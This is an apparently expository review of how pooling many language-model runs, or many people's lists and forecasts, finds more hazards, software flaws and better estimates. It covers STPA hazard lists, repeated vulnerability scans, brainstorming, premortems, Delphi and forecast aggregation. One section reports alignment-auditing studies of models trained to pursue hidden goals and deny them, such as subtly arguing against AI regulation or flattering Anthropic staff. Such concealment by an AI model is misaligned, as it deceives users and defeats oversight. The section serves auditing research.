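The two models' lists of unsafe actions therefore overlap by perhaps 22% to 75%. That range is too wide to tell whether the second model was worth running, because it would have added many new failures at 22% overlap but relatively few at 75%. People would have to judge a sample of the pairs to narrow the range.

This measure also understates overlap when the lists differ greatly in length. If GPT-4o's 45 entries all appeared among Claude Sonnet 4's 183, the match rate would be only 25%, even though GPT-4o had contributed no new entries. A team that pools lists should also report what share of the shorter list appears in the longer one.

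### What several companies' models had in common

Tetteh and colleagues print the lists of losses that four models wrote for the three hardware systems, and conclude that the models agree on substance but differ in depth. For the emergency brake, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 13 losses, Gemini nine, DeepSeek eight and Llama seven. All four included deaths and injuries in collisions, property damage, environmental harm, regulatory trouble and loss of trust or reputation.

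The lists also differed. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mentioned harm from unnecessary braking, but Llama did not. Only Llama mentioned a cyberattack, and only DeepSeek mentioned premature wear of the brakes. A merged list would keep all three. Losses are the broadest entries in STPA, so agreement on them is expected and doesn't show that the models would also agree on the specific failures that cause them.

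None of the four lists of losses for the patient-controlled infusion pump mentions theft of the drug. This may be a shared omission, since such pumps often deliver opioids. The analysis might still have included theft at a later step, but later STPA steps build on the list of losses, so an omission there can carry through to the unsafe control actions.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested how many of 29 known safety principles different models would raise when analysing the researchers' own tool. Twenty-one of the principles concerned the content of an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concerned the software around the model, such as keeping a log of its answers.

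| Models | Principles about content (21) | Principles about the software (8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the models' capability. However, the instructions to both pairs contained all 29 principles, so the test partly measures how well a model applies principles it has been given. The strong pair's result therefore doesn't show that it would have found all eight software principles unaided. In three runs without instructions, the weaker pair raised an average of 4.7 of the eight, compared with 3.0 when it had the full text. The scores also depend on keyword matches, so longer analyses have more chances to score.

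Pooling the models' lists added little in this test. Claude Opus 4.8 alone raised 17 of the 21 content principles, and adding Claude Sonnet 4 brought the total to 18. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 together raised 17 of the 21 content principles and all eight software principles. Claude Sonnet 4 raised all of these by itself. The principles are broad, though, so a model can add new failures to the pool without adding a new principle.

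None of these studies compares the overlap between instances of one model with the overlap between models from different companies on the same system, with people checking the matches. So there is no direct estimate of how many more hazards a team would find by running five companies' models once each than by running the best one five times.

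## Repeated searches where the failures are known or can be checked

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a companion chatbot could fail, so hazard studies can't measure what share of those failures a pooled list contains. Researchers can get closer to measuring this with logic puzzles that have a known set of solutions, software whose flaws were later discovered, and models they deliberately trained to misbehave.

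### A puzzle with a complete answer key

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, gave models puzzles with many right answers and computed all of those answers in advance. In one puzzle, the model sees which squares of a grid are occupied when viewed from above, and proposes an arrangement of stacked blocks that would look like that. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements are possible. The researchers asked for as many answers as there were valid arrangements, and the prompt included the model's earlier answers. They calculated three scores:

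- Validity is the share of answers that fit the view from above.
- Uniqueness is the share of answers that do not repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery is the share of all valid arrangements that the model found.

They then gave the three strongest models a larger version with 125 valid arrangements.

| Model | Validity (27) | Recovery (27) | Validity (125) | Recovery (125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 79.2% |
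| GPT-5 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 95.1% | 100% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.0% | 85.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 62.3% | 48.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 14.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 6.0% | – | – |

In the larger version, the models gave only valid answers but missed between a fifth and a third of the arrangements. On a cause-and-effect puzzle with 160 valid answers, the same three models again gave only valid answers and found 58–72% of them.

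These recovery rates are less poor than they look, because a source that picked valid arrangements completely at random would also repeat itself and would recover only about 63% of them in 125 tries. The models mostly did better, but they could see their earlier answers, which isolated sessions can't, and they still repeated some.

A genetics puzzle gives clearer evidence that models rarely explore some of the possible answers. The model proposes logical rules that could link two parents' traits to a trait in their offspring. In the hardest version, seven models found 17–68% of the valid rules with up to three logical operators and none of those with four or five. Asking for three times as many answers did not reliably help. Of the three models tested, the share of valid rules found rose by 1.8 percentage points in one and fell by 1.4 and 9.9 points in the other two.

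Asking separately for rules of each length helped some models. The reported percentages imply that the test had 49 simple rules and 29 complex ones. When asked this way, Grok 4 found five of the complex rules and three other models found one each. GPT-5's total fell from 30 rules to 24 because fewer requests were left for the simple ones.

However, two yes-or-no traits allow only 16 input-output patterns, so most of these 78 rules must be logically equivalent to another rule on the list. Chen and colleagues count them as separate mechanisms, but a hazard reviewer might call many of them duplicates.

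In a related test with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o found nine, and its written reasoning contained claims that it had covered everything. A model's statement that its list is complete is therefore poor evidence of coverage.

### How findings accumulate over repeated scans

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of the image-processing library Pillow ten times with identical settings. Ordinary software first picked out 8,115 places in the code that resembled past flaws in other programs. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each was flawed.

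Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Only 56 suspected flaws appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one.

| Scans pooled | Distinct suspected flaws (average) | Share of the ten-scan total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

By the Good–Turing formula, an eleventh scan would add about five or six suspected flaws (55/10). A version of Chao's estimator put the total this tool could eventually report at about 302, so the ten scans had found roughly 80% of them. Nobody had confirmed these flaws.

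The judgements within a scan were not independent. GPT-5 mini judged the places in small batches from the same file. When its verdicts varied between scans, those in the same batch tended to change together (correlation 0.71), while changes in different batches were unrelated. A single misreading of a file can therefore add or remove several entries at once.

Scanning with a different model added little more than scanning again with the same one. One GPT-5 mini scan included 72–78% of the suspected flaws that each of three newer OpenAI models reported, about the same share as for another GPT-5 mini scan. Ten GPT-5 mini scans together included 97–99%. A GPT-5 mini scan cost about $161 and a GPT-5.5 scan about $900, so five GPT-5 mini scans cost less than one GPT-5.5 scan and reported more suspected flaws. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how many of each model's reports were correct.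 Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight suspected flaws in the same places, so it may have missed many or raised fewer false alarms.

The gain from repetition varies between tasks. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), several models each searched the same code twice, and reviewers checked the results. An average run contained 68–91% of the confirmed flaws from a model's two runs, so a second run increased the number of confirmed flaws by about 10–47%.

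Progress stopped much sooner in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), where a system tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another, for a combined total of 63 different flaws. Two independent runs with those success rates would have reproduced about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one, and further attempts added none.

Runs can also keep finding the same flaw when a program has several. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents that broke into a mobile application twice almost always used the same flaw both times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tried to avoid this by assigning each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws.

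### Improbable findings and findings out of reach

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux file-sharing code. The code contained a flaw Heelan had already found by hand, in which the program keeps using memory after releasing it. o3 found the flaw in eight runs. Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no flaw and 28 false alarms. The three counts add up to 102, so one may be slightly off or some runs may have produced more than one report.

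A search is worth repeating when each run has an 8% chance of producing a particular finding. Ten runs have a 57% chance of producing it at least once, and 36 runs have a 95% chance. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. At that rate, a 95% chance requires about 300 runs. Narrowing the material can therefore help as much as hundreds of extra runs. However, in the runs on the larger code, o3 also reported a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about.

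Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the known flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in none. A model with a 3% chance of finding a flaw per run would still miss it in all 100 runs about 5% of the time, so zero in 100 does not prove that a model cannot find the flaw. As a rule of thumb, if a model finds nothing in n runs, its chance per run could be as high as 3/n.

Tracing where a search loses each flaw gives a more definite answer. Developers later disclosed 21 flaws in the version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues had scanned.

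| What happened to the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool had no rule for that type of flaw | 8 |
| The tool did not pick out the place for another reason | 6 |
| A filter removed the place before the model saw it | 2 |
| The model saw the place but never reported a flaw | 1 |
| The model reported it in at least one of ten scans | 4 |

A typical scan reported only one of the 21 flaws, so repeating the scan roughly quadrupled the number found. But 16 of the flaws never reached the model, so further scans could not have found them.

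A different search method can find some flaws that repeating the same search can't. Wu and colleagues also tested five combinations of tool and model on wolfSSL, an encryption library with 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. A finding counted as correct if it named the right file and function, so a few matches may be accidental. Their own tool found 33 flaws with GPT-5 mini, and adding a second model, Kimi-K2.5, brought the total to 35. Tools from three other companies, each with its own way of searching, found eight more. No combination found the remaining 21. Four of those were in types of file that none of the tools could read. Another run might have found some of the other 17.

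Different models can also report different flaws in the same code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models review ten small web projects, five times at each of five settings. Claude Opus 4.6, at both of its settings, missed every case of cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported this type of flaw every time. Running Opus 4.6 again would probably have been a poor way to find this type of flaw.

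### Combining audits of a model with a hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and teams who don't know the goal investigate the model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent investigates the model instead of the teams. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity.

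A single agent identified the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had a "super-agent" combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

According to reading-group notes on Boyer (2025), the super-agent started with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier investigations. If each report had a 13% chance of containing the right answer, at least one of the ten would have it 75% of the time. The super-agent succeeded much less often, so it probably overlooked or rejected the right answer in many of its attempts. A union of the reports would have kept the right answer, along with all the wrong ones.

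These figures come from one target model, and the researchers also used the game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be lower elsewhere. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An investigating agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and submitted up to ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in about 37% of attempts.

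One behaviour was to argue subtly against AI regulation. With conversation alone, the agent failed to identify it in one of the models in all sixteen attempts. It succeeded in 88% of attempts when it also had an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that the success rate was exactly zero, but adding the oracle clearly helped more than a few extra attempts would have.

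Another model gave excessive praise only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent often did not see this behaviour in ordinary conversations. A tool that generated messages from many kinds of user happened to produce some from Anthropic researchers, and the difference in the answers revealed the behaviour. The chatbot team could miss a failure in the same way if every session assumed a healthy adult user.

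### The cost of checking false alarms

Repeated runs can add false alarms faster than real findings. Tal and colleagues at Snyk, a security company, compared the Claude reports with the output of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

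Going from one run to five therefore increased matched findings by at most about 14% but more than doubled unmatched findings, from an average of 71 to 161. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a finding matched if its flaw type was right, whereas two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they shared a flaw type, file and line. Some of the unmatched findings were real flaws.

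Even a report that appears in every run needs to be checked by reading the code. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and wasn't connected to a database. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, and it was probably a real one that Snyk's scanner had missed.

Software can check some findings automatically. A memory error usually makes a program crash or triggers a detector. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 memory flaws they sent to the makers of Firefox were real. Many other flaws cause no visible fault. Wu and colleagues obtained evidence for 644 of 2,933 suspected flaws (22%) in 14 projects by running the programs. The rest were not all false alarms, because the tool sometimes could not set up a suitable test.

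Carlini and colleagues also had another instance of the same model check whether each report was real and important. This costs little, but a misconception that appears in every run, like the one about the missing database, might mislead the checking instance too. They sent the most serious reports to human experts before telling the software's developers. Expert review takes time, and the Help Net Security headline *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* indicates that checking has fallen far behind discovery.

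More accurate models reduce the work per finding. Heelan's test on the larger code produced about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. A year later, Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, and that Cloudflare's team considered its false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

The price of a successful run also understates the cost of the search. Carlini and colleagues spent under $50 on the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs produced several dozen other findings and cost just under $20,000, not counting the time people spent checking the findings.

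The chatbot team can test whether the chatbot gives bad advice in a staged crisis, but people must judge whether closing the service would harm lonely users. The team therefore has no equivalent of a crash detector for its whole hazard list. In the forty-item example, raising the number of lists from ten to 100 adds about eight real failure modes. If each of the 90 extra lists also contained one invalid entry that no other list had, reviewers would have to reject 90 entries to find those eight.

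## Human experiments on eliciting lists and forecasts

Methods for pooling people's lists and estimates long predate language models. Some try to prevent dependence by controlling what contributors see before they answer. Others correct for dependence when combining the answers. Experiments on these methods also help separate the benefits of having different ideas from the benefits of avoiding human limitations that a model may not share.

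### Why people list more ideas when they work alone

In a popular 1957 book, Alex Osborn gave the rules of brainstorming: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticize nothing. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) tested this by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of people who had worked alone into nominal groups of four, counting repeated ideas once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had worked together.

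Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the gap. Group members might leave the work to others, hold back ideas for fear of criticism, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking.

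Leaving the work to others explained little of the gap between nominal and talking groups. Students produced more ideas when they expected their individual output to be assessed, but nominal groups still averaged 84 ideas and talking groups 32. Fear of criticism did not explain much either. People working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected judges or classmates to evaluate them, but raising this fear in both nominal and talking groups did not significantly narrow the gap.

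To test production blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and signal lights. A light came on in every room whenever one of the four students spoke. In two conditions, the others had to wait until it went out to speak. The students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Alone | 106.0 |
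| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 102.7 |
| Talking group | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting to speak, unable to hear the others | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting to speak, able to hear the others | 37.7 |

Waiting cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when students couldn't hear anyone else. They had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the effect of waiting was large and highly significant. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so a delay may stop them from developing new ones. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, later simulated such delays for individuals at computer terminals to test whether waiting interferes with thinking.

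Working alone prevents people from influencing one another, but in these experiments it helped mostly because each person produced more ideas. The totals don't show whether the ideas were also more varied. A model instance doesn't lose an idea while another instance is writing, so the results only weakly support isolating instances. Trials with models are needed to determine whether instances should read each other's lists.

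### How often separate people have the same idea

People who work separately might waste effort by repeating one another. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured this repetition in 1,368 ideas from five university courses. In each course, 47 to 63 students worked separately and typically contributed five ideas each, such as a service that seats single airline passengers together. Raters then read lists of about 75 ideas and marked those that were "identical or essentially identical".

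Under the strict rule, two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said so. The looser rule required 50%.

| Topic | Ideas collected | Distinct, strict rule | Distinct, looser rule | Estimated total (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 191 | 2,165 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 216 | 2,735 |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 252 | 2,115 |
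| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 231 | 2,056 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 216 | 1,103 |

Merging duplicates left 87–96% of the entries under the strict rule and 69–87% under the looser one. The narrowest topic, classroom technologies, had the most repetition.

The last column estimates how many distinct ideas an unlimited number of similar students would produce. Kornish and Ulrich used a version of capture–recapture in which each of T possible ideas is equally likely. The expected number of distinct ideas among n entries is then:

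distinct ideas = T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

For classroom technologies, 271 distinct ideas among 311 entries give an estimated total, T, of about 1,100 ideas, with a 95% interval of 806 to 1,493. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more likely than others, the estimates rose by 4–10%. But they based these probabilities on the ideas they had observed, so the totals may still leave out many rare ideas.

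By this formula, 4,000 entries from the 2008 course would contain about 1,800 distinct product ideas. The 4,000 research ideas that Si and colleagues generated on each topic with Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained only about 200 distinct ones. The comparison is very rough, because the tasks and the tests for duplicates differed, and the 1,800 figure extrapolates far beyond the 290 ideas collected. But it suggests that a large group of people repeats itself much less than a model with a fixed prompt.

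Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas into general categories, such as travel or carrying small items. The students had found an estimated 84–90% of the categories but only 9–25% of the distinct ideas. A hazard list could similarly mislead the chatbot team if it had an entry under every heading, including privacy, self-harm and dependence, but was missing most of the specific failures under those headings.

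The students in each course had the same training and assignment, so a more varied group might repeat itself even less. Classmates also rated each idea's value. Ideas in larger clusters of similar ideas had higher ratings in five of the researchers' ten tests and significantly lower ratings in none. Repetition may therefore reflect a widely felt need, but a safety team can't use product ratings to judge how severe a rarely mentioned failure would be.

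### Programs that failed together

People can make the same mistakes even when they rarely have the same ideas. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

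Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. The published counts imply that the average pair of programs failed together on about 13 of the million tests, around 36 times as many as independence would predict.

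About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, and they gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee described this shared pattern of difficulty mathematically.

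Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had already acknowledged in the original paper that the programs were much smaller than most real-time systems and that the result may not extend to other applications. They also noted that the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the common mistakes. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such faults. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

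The results are less discouraging for large pools. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so the majority was always right. The shared faults mattered for pools of two or three, which are the sizes that engineers could usually afford. On a harder task, all 27 might have failed together. The experiment also couldn't detect a mistake that every program shared with the reference program.

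### Imagining that the project has already failed

Changing the question is another way to get more ideas from each contributor. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the premortem, a meeting in which the leader tells a team that its project has failed and asks what went wrong. As in a nominal group, each person writes down reasons separately, and the team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have recorded them all. The leader uses the list to improve the plan.

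The premortem's scientific basis is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but *The premortem*, a page on Jason Collins's blog, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. A longer list from each person also does not guarantee an equally large gain after the lists are merged, because several people may add the same reason.

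A later experiment, which Jason Collins's blog also describes, is closer to hazard identification. Gallop and colleagues (2016) gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. Experts who did not know which method each team had used scored the results. Premortem teams listed significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They were also better at identifying the severe, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

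This is better evidence than a count of reasons, because the answers could be partly checked against the real project. But it doesn't show which part of the premortem helped. If the brainstorming teams talked from the beginning, the gain could come from people writing on their own rather than from imagining the failure.

Other studies of premortems have measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students evaluate a plan for responding to an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, studied 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the exercise alone and those who did it with a group. Lower confidence may make a team more willing to change a plan, but it doesn't measure how many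 failure modes the team has found.

Premortems can also lead people to leave out the same causes. In Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), people who imagined their own future failure tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. A chatbot company's staff might list hackers and new regulations but leave out their own decision to close the service. Giving each person a different failure to explain, such as a data leak, a lawsuit or a lonely user's suicide, could make the lists overlap less.

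In a premortem, people imagine that a project has failed and separately write lists of possible reasons. Writing separately prevents them from influencing one another, but asking everyone the same question does not prevent shared blind spots.

### What happens when people see other people's estimates

Talking affects forecasts differently. A person with only one number to report has little to forget while waiting, but may move towards other people's numbers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested for this effect in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the average estimate of their group of twelve, or everyone's individual estimates.

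When the students saw others' estimates, their own became more alike, but the group average did not become more accurate. The range of estimates narrowed so much that the truth was more often near its edge or outside it, while the students became more confident. A decision-maker who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

Farrell (2011) pointed out in a published comment, *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd*, that the individual students' estimates had improved. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the three contributors who predicted 110, 130 and 150 complaints each move halfway towards their average. Their estimates become 120, 130 and 140. Their average squared error and their disagreement both fall by 200, but their average is still 130. The true number was 100, so the squared error of the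 average is still 900.

The average improves if the people with better estimates change them less. If the person who said 110 keeps that estimate while the others move to 130 and 140, the average falls to about 127 and its squared error to 711. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that group averages became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because more accurate people tended to revise less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

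Keeping several groups separate can combine the advantages of discussion and independence. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Members of a group could influence one another's answers through discussion, but the groups had not spoken to each other.

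### Delphi, IDEA and forecasting teams

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets a panel of experts exchange information without meeting. A facilitator sends the experts a question, which they answer privately. The facilitator returns an anonymous summary, such as the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and often asks experts outside that range for their reasons. The experts read the summary and reasons and can then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the median or average of the last round becomes the panel's estimate.

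Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to dominate and easier for others to change their minds. In a review of experiments, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than simple averages of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. But the summary can draw people towards a wrong median, as it did in Zurich. The written reasons may matter more than the numbers, because they help people decide whether to change their estimates.

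Delphi panels can produce both forecasts and lists. Many begin with an open round in which experts list issues, and a facilitator merges these before anyone rates them. In later rounds the experts try to reach agreement. Like a majority vote, this could remove a serious failure mode that only one expert understood.

The IDEA protocol, which Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested in a forecasting tournament, allows open discussion but only between two private estimates. Its name stands for its four steps:

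1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the question and estimates privately.
2. **Discuss:** the experts see the anonymous estimates, compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate:** each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate:** the facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by taking their average.

For a quantity, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the truth lies in the range. Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the facilitator rescales their ranges before averaging them. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the confidence wanted, then:

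new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a reviewer expects 120 complaints about the chatbot next month, with a range of 80 to 200 and 60% confidence. A 90% range would extend 1.5 times as far from 120 on each side, from 60 to 240. The rescaling is only a convention, but it avoids averaging one expert's 60% range with another's 95% range.

The protocol first prevents people from influencing each other and then allows it, in the hope that they will exchange facts instead of copying numbers. It produces an estimate, but a team could also use the first two steps to produce a list. The team would collect private lists before the discussion and add new items afterwards, without removing any item merely because others did not think of it.

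The Good Judgment Project provides some of the best evidence that discussion can help forecasters. It recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and criticized each other's reasoning, but each entered their own forecast.

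Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that working in teams and short training in probability each improved accuracy. Grouping the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams improved it further. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), report that ordinary teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

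These results are compatible with those of Lorenz and colleagues, whose students saw numbers without reasons. In the tournament, one team member could share a news report that the others had missed. Frequent feedback on accuracy may also have taught forecasters whom to trust. Working in teams made forecasters less independent, but the information they gained outweighed that loss.

### Correcting a pooled forecast

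When people have already made their forecasts, a team can still adjust how it combines them. Averages of probabilities are often too close to 50%, partly because each forecaster knows only some of the evidence. Extremizing moves the average, p, away from 50%:

extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1, the forecast stays the same. Larger values of a move it further towards 0 or 1.

Suppose three reviewers each start with a 50% forecast that a regulator will investigate the chatbot. Each then learns a different fact that raises their forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, so the average is also 70%. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds, giving (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The formula gives the same result with a = 3. If all three reviewers had learned the same fact, 70% would already be right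 and a should be 1.

Extremizing therefore corrects for evidence that forecasters do not share, so it is less necessary when they share more. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that random errors also pull averages towards the middle, because a person who ought to say 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards. Tetlock and Gardner report that extremizing helped the Good Judgment Project's ordinary teams but did little for its elite teams, which were better at sharing information.

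Twenty instances of one model with the same prompt have almost no separate evidence. If they agree on 70%, that agreement is not a reason to raise the forecast to 93%, and raising it could make the team more confident in a mistake caused by a shared bias. The team would first need to find, on settled questions, that the model's average forecasts are too cautious.

Extremizing away from 50% can also move forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction. Suppose a failure has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each of three reviewers knows a different fact that doubles the odds, so each forecasts 18%. Together, the facts raise the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%, but the formula with a = 3 would lower the forecast to about 1%. When forecasters start from a known base rate, the correction should move the average away from that rate rather than away from 50%.

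Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, address a different problem, which is that some forecasters add little or make the average worse. Their contribution-weighted model uses settled questions to measure how the crowd's accuracy changes when one person is left out. With Brier scores, for which lower is better, the calculation is:

contribution of a person = average score of the crowd without that person − average score of the whole crowd

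People with a negative contribution get no weight, and the rest get weights in proportion to their contributions. The method can favour an independent forecaster who isn't especially accurate, as in this example with one event that happened and one that didn't.

| Forecaster | Event that happened | Event that didn't | Own Brier score | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.0085 | 35% |
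| Ben | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.0085 | 35% |
| Carla | 40% | 40% | 0.260 | 0.0072 | 30% |

Carla scores worse than someone who always says 50%, but she receives nearly as much weight as the others. Ana and Ben make identical forecasts, so either can partly replace the other, while Carla's lower forecast helps when both are too high. Two questions are far too few for reliable weights. Budescu and Chen used 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events, and their model did better than both a simple average and an average weighted by individual accuracy. It also worked on economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

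Aitchison and colleagues used the same leave-one-out method to measure how much worse a team of models did without Grok 4. Contribution weighting corrects for overlap between forecasters after the fact, but it requires a record of resolved questions similar to the new ones. For lists, the equivalent measure would be the number of confirmed failure modes that only one contributor found.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) developed a correction that needs no track record. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most:

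surprise = actual share − average predicted share

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and expect 80% of people to agree, on average. The other 40 know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get it wrong, so they expect 65% to say yes. The average prediction is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 65%, or 74% yes and 26% no. The actual share of "no" answers is 40%, 14 points more than predicted, so the rule picks "no" even though most people said yes.

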